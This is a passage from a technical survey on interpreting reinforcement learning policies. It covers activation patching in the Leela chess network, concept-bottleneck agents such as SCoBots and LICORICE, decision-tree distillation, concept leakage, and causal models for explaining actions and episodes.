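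*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of the chess program Leela. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the network by itself chooses a move from the current position in one pass. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch the activations of one square at a time.

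"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the chess network Leela, when choosing a move, considers the move it will play after the opponent's reply, called the third move. The paper uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. It pairs each puzzle with a donor position, made by changing a single piece or square in a way that greatly affects Leela's choice of move but barely affects the weaker network's. Simple rules of thumb should mostly miss such a change.

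In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important square with no special role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55. A probe identified the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

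One component in a later layer passes information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves in some positions. It doesn't show how often the network does this in ordinary games, because looking ahead was especially likely to help in these puzzles.

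*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the results to the network's fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh is weak. The opponent's moves are a puzzling exception, because probes could read them too, but patching the squares where they land had little effect of its own. The network may not use this information, or the information may be spread over too many places. Jenner and colleagues also suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse, in which case the network could use the variable fully without the patch lowering the score.

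A variable can also affect the scores without determining the action. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose at each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another. Patching in these puzzles still showed the third move affecting the score of the correct first move, though somewhat less strongly than in solved puzzles.

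Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour safe moves over aggressive ones, while most of these puzzles require a sacrifice. Steering the network against that preference recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. So the look-ahead worked, but another influence outweighed it. An explanation of the move the network actually played must therefore include the preference for safety as well. A drop in log odds can't show this. For a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, the better test is whether an intervention changes which action scores highest.

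### Activations that don't occur naturally

Patching, like editing pixels, can put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. For example, changing Agent A's record of the pill but not its record of the floor would create a combination that never occurred in training.

An unnatural state need not be a problem. In the strip network, h is always −1 or +1, so a value of +5.5 is unnatural, but the action depends only on the sign of h. Grant and colleagues generalise this, treating a change as harmless to a claim about behaviour if, for every natural state, the later layers give the same output with or without the change. The change may still matter for a claim about what happens between input and output.

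A small alteration shows the harmful kind. Suppose the network goes right if

h + max(0, q − 2) > 0

In ordinary play, q is −1 or +1, so the second term is always zero and only h affects the decision. With the coin on the left, patching in q from a run with the coin on the right sets it to +1, and the agent still correctly goes left. Setting q to 5.5 instead gives −1 + 3.5 = 2.5, and the agent goes right, which makes q appear to carry the decision even though it doesn't in ordinary play.

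Large hand-picked values are therefore weaker evidence than values from real runs, and Mini and colleagues' patching result deserves more weight than their +5.5 edit. The edit is still hard to dismiss, because an accidental disturbance might well change where the agent goes but is unlikely to send it repeatedly to the place the researchers had chosen. In Bush and colleagues' tests, a disturbance could more easily produce the intended result by accident, because there were only two routes.

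Values from real runs can also form an unnatural combination with the activations around them. For researchers training a method to choose what to patch, Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that keeps the patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues' method of erasing only a channel's memory has a similar purpose, since the network then computes the new value itself.

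### Parallel routes

If a network has several routes from a variable to the action, blocking one may not change the action, just as darkening one pixel of a two-pixel coin did not. Suppose the strip network has three copies of h and goes right if their sum is positive. With the coin on the left, the sum is −3. Patching any one copy raises the sum to −1, so the agent still goes left. Patching any two raises it to +1, and the agent goes right.

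Patching activations in groups solves this. In a memoryless network whose later layers depend only on the patched layer, replacing that whole layer always reproduces the donor's output. Researchers can start with the whole layer and leave out activations until the effect disappears. But even if they treat each channel as a unit, a layer with 128 channels has 2^128 possible groups, or about 3 × 10^38, so they can test only a tiny fraction and need some idea of which ones to try.

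A negative result for one component is therefore weak evidence, both for the opponent's moves in chess and for any conclusion that the maze agent's other 117 channels do not respond to the cheese. The Sokoban ablations are more informative. Erasing 37 of the 59 path channels (63%) produced 72% of the full drop in performance, so the remaining channels evidently did little to compensate.

### A direction that works without being used

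Some methods patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several activations, instead of the activations themselves. Grant and colleagues report that Makelov and others found that patching such a direction can change behaviour because it combines a part that the network ignores with a part that is normally inactive.

The strip can illustrate this too. Suppose the network has h and two more activations, n and d, and goes right if

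h + 2d > 0

Let n be −1 when the coin is on the left and +1 when it is on the right, but suppose n has no effect on the action. Let d be 0 for every real image. Then only h determines the action in ordinary play.

Now consider the direction that weights n and d equally, v = (1, 1)/√2. With the coin on the left, (n, d) is (−1, 0), and in a donor run with the coin on the right it is (1, 0). Patching only the component along v gives

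(−1, 0) + v [v · (2, 0)] = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

So d becomes 1, h + 2d = −1 + 2 = 1, and the agent goes right. The reverse patch makes it go left. A probe along v would also read the coin's side perfectly, because n varies with it. The network never uses this variable in ordinary play, even though a probe can read it and patching it controls the action.

Patching the two parts separately exposes the trick. Neither patch has any effect, because the network doesn't use n, and d is 0 in the donor run as well. Comparing the patched values with those from ordinary runs also helps, since d is never 1 for a real image. These checks are easy with two activations but harder with thousands, where many different directions can give the same result.

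This objection applies less to single channels that vary in ordinary play, which is one advantage of the path channels over probes. Researchers can also answer it by following the weights from the variable to the action and checking whether the connection is active in normal runs. Taufeeque and colleagues could do much of this in a network with 1.29 million weights. Leela's network has about 109 million, and Jenner and colleagues say they can't yet describe precisely how it looks ahead.

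## Can a policy be built to decide through named variables?

Instead of searching a trained network for the variables behind its decisions, a designer can choose the variables first and build the policy around them. A policy with a concept bottleneck computes a short list of named quantities, or concepts, and chooses its action from those alone:

a = g(c(o))

Here c turns the observation into concepts, such as the position of a ball, and g turns the concepts into an action. Every policy can be factorised this way, but in this case the designer chooses the concepts in advance. In the strip, c might output the side the coin is on, and g might output a move towards that side. The image can then affect the action only through the concepts, so the concepts are mediators by construction. We intervene on a concept by overwriting its value and running g.

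Training usually requires images labelled with the correct concept values. As Ye, Milani and colleagues explain in *LICORICE* (2024), earlier researchers trained both parts at once by minimising

L = L_RL + λ L_concept

The first term falls as the agent earns more reward, the second falls as its concept values approach the labels, and λ sets their relative weight.

### Objects, relations and actions

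Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build the parts separately. Their agents, which they call SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects in recent frames, with properties such as type, position and size.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds.
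3. An action selector chooses an action from these numbers.

The selector starts as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers then copy it into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In a skiing game, one tree steers right when the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

Trees benefit more than networks from having relations as inputs. A tree tests one number at a time, so it needs many tests to tell from two separate positions whether a paddle is above a ball, but only one if it receives the difference between them. Without relations, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games, while the networks did clearly worse in only one.

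The table compares SCoBots with ordinary image networks after 20 million frames of training. In the guided version, people removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Ordinary network | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
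| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The bottleneck seems to barely lower scores here, but the comparison favours SCoBots because their object extractor read positions from the console's memory, while the ordinary networks had to learn to find objects in the image. The ordinary networks' scores also depend heavily on the settings. On an older version of the games, after the same amount of training, they scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The large improvement in Skiing came with extra rewards for approaching the flags and for speed, so it doesn't show the effect of the bottleneck alone.

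### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an unguided SCoBot that played Pong and found that the agent largely ignored the ball. It based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. They also found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue.

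Researchers tested this dependence by making the opponent invisible but leaving it playing. SCoBots and ordinary networks both dropped to about the level of random play. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had not revealed the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles as important.

Hiding the opponent also makes the image unfamiliar, which could by itself disrupt an ordinary network. A second test avoids much of this problem by keeping the opponent visible but still while the ball approaches the agent. This change ruined the play of the PPO agent that Blüml and colleagues tested but did little harm to their IMPALA agent, so networks that play Pong differ in how much they depend on the opponent.

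Delfosse and colleagues removed the dependence by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new SCoBots played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Their action selector never receives the opponent's position, so we know without an experiment that the selector ignores it. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball reportedly also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

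The original SCoBot learned the same shortcut as ordinary networks, so a bottleneck doesn't prevent an agent from using a bad cue, but it makes the cue much easier to find and remove. Other shortcuts can remain, however. When Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered Atari games in 2025, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, 20%. Colour changes had little effect on agents that act on objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops.

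### Training with fewer labels

Atari's memory supplies concept labels for free, but few environments do. The joint training method used between 1 million and 15 million labels in the five environments that Ye and colleagues studied. Their own method, LICORICE, reduces this to between 300 and 5,000 by repeating four steps:

1. Let the current policy play, and keep a random selection of frames so that they aren't nearly identical.
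2. Train several concept networks on the existing labels, and ask for labels on the frames where they disagree most.
3. Train c on all the labels collected so far.
4. Freeze c and train g by reinforcement learning.

Repeating the steps matters because a better policy reaches situations that a weaker one never reaches. The agents earned nearly all the reward that an agent with perfect concept values could earn, using 300 labels for each of two grid worlds, 500 for balancing a pole, 3,000 for Boxing and 5,000 for Pong.

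These results depend on the labels being correct. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, supplied them instead, the agents earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in the grid worlds but less than 25% in the other environments. Its labels for Pong were wrong 87% of the time. Newer models may label images better, but *CDE* (2025) still treats such labels as noisy guidance for training and does not make the policy act on them directly.

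Ye and colleagues also intervened on the concepts. In the environments with discrete concepts, they randomly changed each value with 20% probability, which greatly reduced the reward. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, and the reward gradually recovered. In one grid world, changing only whether the door was open was enough to change the action. Similar tests on ordinary networks require researchers to find the variable first, with probes or by other means.

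### Copying a network into a tree

Designers can also start with an ordinary network and train a more readable model to imitate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 34 works that do this, half of which use decision trees.

SCoBots get their trees from VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). First the network plays, and a tree learns to predict its actions. Then the tree plays, and the network supplies its own action for each state the tree reaches. The next tree learns from all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. States where a wrong action would lose more reward get more weight in training.

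For Pong, this produced a 769-node tree that scored 21.0, the maximum, as did the network. The tree needs at most 16 tests to choose an action, so a person can trace a single decision. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't carry out a deep tree's computations themselves. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% less than the network it copied.

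The Pong tree doesn't necessarily explain how the network chose its actions, because the two had different inputs. The network, a DQN, received images that included the opponent's paddle. The tree received only the motion of the ball and of its own paddle, so it couldn't use the opponent even if the network did. Delfosse and colleagues later found that other DQN agents failed when the opponent was invisible. Because the ball and the opponent move together, a tree that tracks the ball can choose the same actions as a network that tracks the opponent.

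Two policies that agree in ordinary play may still use different variables, as with policies F and G in the strip. Equal scores are even weaker evidence that they use the same variables, because VIPER gives little weight to disagreements that reduce reward only slightly.

Bastani and colleagues trained a 31-node decision tree to copy a network that played a simplified, one-player version of Pong. Both earned the maximum reward, but a program that searched for possible failures found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss it. The network didn't have this fault. After adding a node to the tree, the researchers proved that it would never lose.

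A tree is therefore much better as a replacement for a network than as an explanation of it. If the tree itself plays, its tests determine its actions, and software can check them for every possible state. This is why the SCoBot's tree is good evidence about the SCoBot. The claim that ordinary networks follow the opponent depends instead on the experiments that hid or stopped the opponent.

### Concepts that carry extra information

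A concept's predicted value may encode more than the probability that the named concept is present (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). Researchers call this leakage.

The strip agent from earlier runs if the coin is at either end and walks otherwise. Suppose its only concept is "the coin is on the left", which c represents as a number between 0 and 1.

| Image | Concept value | Action |
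| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 | 0.9 | Run left |
| 0100 | 1.0 | Walk left |
| 0010 | 0.0 | Walk right |
| 0001 | 0.1 | Run right |

Every value rounds to the correct answer, but g can also compute the coin's exact position from the decimals. If someone sees the image 1000 and corrects 0.9 to 1.0, the agent walks when it should run.

Joint training can encourage leakage, because the reward term favours any concept values that help g choose well. LICORICE removes this incentive by freezing c while it trains g, although c may still pass on extra information by accident. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes two measures of leakage, one between the concepts and the task and one between concepts.

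One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to make each concept strictly 0 or 1 before the agent uses it. In the strip, this would stop the leak, but the agent would lose the information it needs to decide when to run. It would need a second concept for whether the coin is at an end. Leakage can therefore hide that the list of concepts is incomplete.

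*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage matters less than critics think. It examines a model with 22 activations for named concepts and 500 others that training didn't tie to any concept. It argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable, and a partial explanation is still useful.

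The second point seems right, but interventions make the criticism precise. We can hold the named facts fixed and change whatever else g receives. If the action changes, those facts don't fully explain it. In the strip, changing 0.9 to 1.0 alters the speed but not the direction. So "it went left because the coin was on the left" is still a good explanation of the direction, but the speed needs another one.

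### Concepts missing from the list

If the list of named variables omits something important, and the listed variables carry no hidden information about it, the agent has to treat situations that differ only in that respect alike. For example, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that the object-based concepts in SCoBots don't cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit on how much reward an incomplete list can cost. Take any two states with identical concept values, and compare the expected future reward of the same action in each. If the largest such difference is ε, the best policy that uses the concepts loses at most

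2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall. Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the limit is 20,000ε, so it is usually far too loose to predict the actual loss.

Their experiments measure the loss in performance more directly, with scores from 0 to 100. In a pole-balancing task, an agent with three yes-or-no concepts, each 95% accurate, scored 77. Agents with only two concepts scored at most 38, and agents whose concepts were 85% accurate scored at most 43. An accuracy of 95% was enough for a score of 93 in a grid world, but not for good performance in Pong or in a simulation of insulin dosing.

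Raman and colleagues also choose the concepts automatically, picking from a large set of candidates those that best separate states in which the same action has different consequences. When the method selected a quarter of the candidates and the concepts were perfectly accurate, it beat three simpler methods in four of five environments, by between 5% and 159%, but did poorly in Pong. The method estimates the consequences of actions from an existing policy. The concepts it selects are useful for making good decisions, but the existing policy may not have used them.

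### From pixels to concepts

Even with a complete list of concepts and no leakage, only g is easy to interpret. The other part, c, is usually an image network, and how it maps pixels to concepts is as hard to explain as how an ordinary policy maps pixels to actions.

SCoBots initially avoided detecting objects in images by reading the console's memory. To imitate a real object detector, Delfosse and colleagues made objects disappear 5% of the time and added random errors to their positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with neural action selectors still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. Real detectors can also make systematic errors, such as repeatedly missing the ball when it is near a paddle. Raman and colleagues prove that even very accurate concepts can fail badly if their errors occur in the worst possible states.

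*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the memory readings with object detectors that learn from images without labels. SCoBots can then run without access to a game's memory, but their first stage is again an opaque network.

That network could bring back the problem in Pong. Suppose c learns to report the ball's height from images of ordinary games, where the opponent's paddle is almost always level with the ball. It could learn to read the height from the paddle instead of the ball. The tree would then mention only the ball, but the policy would still depend on the paddle, even if the opponent were deleted from the list of concepts. To detect this, one would have to stop the opponent's paddle from moving and check whether c still reported the ball's true height.

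## What explains a whole episode of behaviour?

Most of the experiments so far explain one action at a time. An agent takes many actions in an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, and "why did the agent do that?" can then ask three different things:

- What in the agent's input produced the action?
- What did the action bring about?
- Why did the episode succeed or fail?

The answers can differ even in a simple case. One of Déletang and colleagues' agents fetched the key almost every time, even when the door was open. Consider two episodes in which it does this and then reaches the reward.

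| Question | Door closed | Door open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What in the input produced the choice to fetch the key? | Not the closed door, since the agent fetches the key either way | Not the open door, for the same reason |
| What did fetching the key bring about? | The door opened | A detour |
| Why did the episode succeed? | The agent had the key when it reached the door | The door was open from the start |

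In the first episode, the closed door explains why the agent needed the key but not why it went to get it, even though it would be natural to say that the agent fetched the key because the door was closed.

### Following an action's effects

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) answer the second question with what they call an action influence model, a structural causal model of the environment in which each arrow is labelled with an action. A variable X has a separate equation, F_{X,A}, for each action A that affects it.

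The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the reward. Building a depot raises the number of depots, which allows the agent to have more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the explanation keeps only its first and last links.

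The method can also explain why the agent didn't do something else. In one case, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and someone asks why it built another depot instead of more barracks. The method's answer is that more depots are more desirable, since the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. This answer comes from comparing the agent's one depot with the three it would have in a situation where, according to the model, barracks would be the right choice. The method calculates the answer from the model alone, without giving the policy a game with three depots to check whether it would build barracks.

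People drew the graph by hand, so the directions of its arrows are assumptions. Madumal and colleagues estimated the sizes of the effects by fitting the equations to data recorded during training.

They tested the models by predicting the agent's next action. They assumed the agent tries to follow the best policy, so they predicted the action whose equation implies the largest change in its variable. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In five standard control problems, accuracy ranged from 56.4% to 86.0%, depending on the problem and the type of equation.

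They also ran a study with 120 people, divided equally among four kinds of explanation. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, then predicted its next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
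| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

People without explanations scored barely above 8, the score someone would get by always answering "I don't know". The basic causal chains led to significantly higher scores than no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed chains did not, and none of the explanations significantly affected trust.

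The chains clearly helped people predict the agent, but this may be because people learned the game from them. Participants rated their experience of StarCraft II at only 2.02 out of 5 on average. Someone who learns that depots allow a larger army can predict what many sensible players will do. To test this, the study would have needed a group that learned how the game works without hearing anything about this agent.

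### Learning the graph from recorded play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, infer the causal graph from recorded play, so people only have to choose the variables. The method tests whether each variable at one time step, including the actions, helps predict each variable at the next step when all the other inputs are known. If it does, the method draws an arrow from the first to the second.

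Knowing the other inputs matters because the policy makes actions depend on the state. Suppose a lunar lander fires its engine whenever it is low. Its height then predicts its speed a moment later, even if only the engine affects the speed. This correlation disappears among moments when the engine fires with equal strength. If each height produced its own exact engine strength, there would be no moments with equal strength but different heights to compare. For their own lunar lander, Yu and colleagues added noise to the policy's actions while recording 150,000 steps.

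The method infers the graph from observation, so the graph's correctness depends on assuming that the variables include every common cause, that variables at the next step do not affect one another within that step, and that no two effects cancel exactly. In a test environment built to contain misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. A version that used the network's attention weights without first inferring a graph identified 90.0%.

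To explain an action, the method simulates the agent's next few steps and traces the paths from the action to the reward. In a small StarCraft II task, for example, the agent earns reward for each marine it produces. The agent builds supply depots, increasing their number from 7 to 11. The number of barracks rises from 1 to 6 within three steps, and the number of marines rises from 0 to 6 within four.

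Missing arrows are harder to interpret. The graph for this task has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues reasonably infer that the agent hadn't tried building enough workers for the data to reveal the effect. For the lunar lander, the method found nothing that affects whether the craft comes to rest, and they conclude that coming to rest isn't an important consideration in the policy. That doesn't follow, because by their own account the recordings gave too few opportunities to find its causes, so the missing arrows aren't evidence that coming to rest is unimportant in the policy.

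### Does the agent pursue these effects?

Both kinds of model describe how the environment responds to actions. An action influence model uses actions as labels on arrows, so no arrow can point to an action. In the graph that Yu and colleagues learn, actions are exogenous, so the model leaves out their causes. They prove that, under their assumptions, the arrows are the same whatever policy produced the data. Two agents that respond to different things therefore have the same graph, and the policy affects the explanation only through the actions it takes.

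To get from "building depots leads to more marines" to "the agent built depots in order to get more marines", we have to assume that the agent pursues that effect. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the work on action influence models, describes those models as capturing relationships in the "agent's knowledge about the world". But people supplied their causal graph, and the policy's network may contain nothing like it.

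The CoinRun agent shows how this can go wrong. When researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it. But in an ordinary level, running right leads to the coin, and the coin brings the reward, so tracing these effects would suggest that the agent runs right to get the coin.

A reasonable defence is that training makes rewarded actions more likely, so an action's usual effects help to explain why the policy came to choose it. This defence is strongest when Yu and colleagues train a policy on experience simulated by the causal model, because the model's predictions then shape the policy's weights. They argue that training this way makes explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. After training, though, the policy is a separate network that chooses actions without using the causal model.

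Researchers can test the assumption by changing whether an action has its usual effect, in a way that the agent can observe. For example, an agent does not need the key if the door is already open. Déletang and colleagues' other agent took the key much less often when the door was open, which is good evidence that the key's use in opening the door influenced the agent's choice. The same explanation would be misleading for the agent that takes the key whether or not the door is open.

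### Inferring strategy from replays

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also infers a graph from observation, but its arrows connect variables that describe the game instead of being labelled with actions. Experts choose these variables. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, they are mostly counts of each side's units and buildings.

For every pair of variables, the method fits a model that predicts the change in the second from the values of the first and all the remaining variables. It then estimates the effect of raising the first variable from 0 to 1 on a standardised scale, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. One graph summarises all the recorded games, and smaller graphs show the estimated effects in particular situations.

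This requires that there be no hidden confounders. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that the list includes all the relevant variables, but a list of counts leaves out where the units are. Enemies close to the base might kill workers and also lead the agent to build ranged units. The method could then draw an arrow from ranged units to workers even if neither affected the other. Zhang and colleagues do include elapsed time, which could otherwise be a confounder because many counts change together as a game goes on.

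An arrow can also reflect both the policy and the rules of the game. More barracks lead to more light units partly because barracks produce them and partly because this agent chooses to make them. The negative arrows between the agent's own heavy and ranged units are more informative about the policy, because they suggest that it trades one off against the other. However, in the summary graph, these two arrows disappear when the required interval widens from 95% to 99%.

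Zhang and colleagues tested whether the graphs could predict the agent's actions in four domains. For this test, they included the actions among the variables.

| Domain | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL was the most accurate in every domain except CartPole. The test included only situations where the graph showed at least one cause for the action, so we don't know how well the method would do in others. More importantly, accurate predictions don't show that the arrows are right, since the floor in the maze also predicted the choices of the agent that went to the pill. The researchers had the trained agents, so they could have tested the arrows that lead to actions by changing the agents'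 inputs.

In a small study, eight experienced players of strategy games answered questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS. They got 8 out of 8 right with the causal graphs, and 4 out of 8 without them but with SHAP values and access to earlier states. If we treat the sixteen answers as independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. One example question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, which is the kind of relationship the graph displays. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and say their graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning.

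### Causes from earlier time steps

The first question, what produced an action, can also be answered by looking at earlier states in the episode. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, score how much each feature of the current or an earlier state affects the current action. In their graph, unlike in an action influence model, the action is a variable with its own causes.

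They explain the method with a policy that decides how much to irrigate a crop, based on humidity, crop weight and radiation. Humidity affects the decision directly, and also indirectly through the crop's weight. To score a feature, the method first works out what the random influences must have been, given what happened. It then changes the feature by a small amount δ, keeps those influences fixed and recalculates everything that depends on the feature. The score is

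|new action − actual action| / δ

Suppose that the amount of irrigation is

I = 10 − 0.6H + 0.3C

where H is humidity and C is crop weight, and that each extra unit of humidity adds 0.5 to the crop weight. Raising humidity by 1 then changes irrigation by

−0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.45

so humidity scores 0.45. If we changed only the humidity reading that the policy receives, irrigation would fall by 0.6. The first number describes a change in the field and the second a change in the input, so both can be correct.

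Earlier actions also get scores. If each unit of irrigation adds 0.4 to the next day's humidity and has no other effect on the next decision, one more unit today changes tomorrow's irrigation by 0.4 × (−0.45) = −0.18. This influence passes through the environment, so it exists even if the policy has no memory.

Here, the graph is given and the researchers fit its equations to recorded episodes. They carry out the interventions in the fitted model, not in the environment. If the graph is missing an arrow, or if two features always vary together, the scores can be wrong even though the calculation is causal in form. The method also estimates the policy's equation from data, which seems unnecessary because the researchers have the policy and could run it directly.

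When there are only a few possible actions, a small change to a feature often leaves the action the same, so a score based on the action is zero. Gradients have the same problem. Wang and colleagues offer a second score, based on the predicted future reward, but acknowledge that this score can pick out features that don't affect the decision. For example, pests reduce the expected harvest but may have no effect on how much the policy irrigates.

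### Perturbing the actions in an episode

To find out why an episode succeeded or failed, we can change what the agent does and see how the result changes. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) run a trained policy in a simulator and add a small random shift to its actions before they take effect. The policy then continues from the resulting state. For each of two tasks, they use 100,000 sets of shifts and run 100 episodes with each set.

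From these episodes, they learn a causal model with only two variables:

Y = αZ + noise

Y is the total reward, and Z is a single number that summarises the states and actions. One learned function, τ, calculates Z from the episode, and another, ω, converts the list of shifts into one shift in Z.

Suppose an episode has two actions and the total reward is 2A₁ − A₂ plus noise. Then τ can be 2A₁ − A₂, and ω can be 2δ₁ − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the shifts in the two actions. If we raise the first action by 1 and the second by 2, Z shifts by 2 − 2 = 0, so the model correctly predicts no change in the average reward.

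Training makes the small model respond to the shifts as much like the real episodes as possible. This is an approximate version of the consistency condition from causal abstraction, averaged over the random shifts. To keep the result readable, τ adds up a separate contribution from each variable at each time step. A plot can then show, for example, that a certain joint angle at a certain moment goes with high reward.

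The method assumes from the start that Z causes Y. It learns from interventions how to calculate Z and which shifts change it. Its claims about shifting actions therefore have experimental support, unlike causal arrows inferred from replays.

### When is there only one summary?

A flexible method might find many summaries that fit equally well, and then none of them would be a trustworthy explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that the summary is unique, apart from multiplying it by a number or adding a constant, under these conditions:

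- Random noise is added to each variable in the detailed model, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density p whose Fourier transform is never zero. Gaussian noise satisfies this.
- Z has some effect on Y, so α isn't zero.
- The two models match exactly for every possible shift of every state and action.

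The proof is short. Suppose that two summaries both work with the same α, and let d(u) be the difference between them when the noise is u. Both must predict the same average reward for every shift i, so

∫ p(u − i) d(u) du = 0

Taking Fourier transforms turns this into p̂(ξ) · d̂(ξ) = 0. Since p̂ is never zero, d̂ must be zero everywhere. Then d is also zero, so the two summaries are the same.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact summary exists, but a second result constructs one for a narrower class of models. Kekić and colleagues generated ten random models from that class, and their method found the correct summary.

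The experiments with trained policies don't meet the conditions, because they shift the actions but not the states, the number of shifts is finite, and the match is approximate. Kekić and colleagues suspect that infinitely many summaries can fit equally well when the shifts leave out part of the possible range. Their findings about policies therefore need separate checks.

### The pendulum and the table tennis robot

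In the first task, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. The method showed that one policy did better when it swung the pendulum clockwise than counterclockwise. This is surprising because the task is symmetrical and the starting positions are spread evenly. A direct comparison of average rewards from the two sides confirmed the difference, which an earlier, linear version of the method did not detect.

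For a second policy, ω indicated that more negative torque would increase the reward. The pendulum's motion showed that this policy often failed to hold it upright, let it tip over in the positive direction and then pushed it through a full turn. More negative torque at the top would have kept it from falling.

The second task was a simulated robot arm that returns table tennis balls. The method associated high reward with swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and forward at contact, and low reward with swinging forward too early. It also suggested that the robot had more trouble with balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table. Consistent with this, more of the 400 missed balls passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side.

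These findings rest on two kinds of evidence. The advice about torque comes from shifting the torque. The finding about difficult balls comes from natural variation between episodes, because shifting the arm's movements can't change the ball's flight before it reaches the racket. This variation is still good evidence if the simulator chooses the ball's path at random, because the path then has no common cause with the rest of the episode. The same is true of the pendulum's starting side.

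None of this explains why the policies choose their actions. The first pendulum policy swings worse in one direction, but the result doesn't show which part of its observation leads it to apply the wrong torque. The method also starts from variables such as angles and positions, so for policies that act on images, Kekić and colleagues suggest first using saliency maps or segmentation, which divides a picture into objects.
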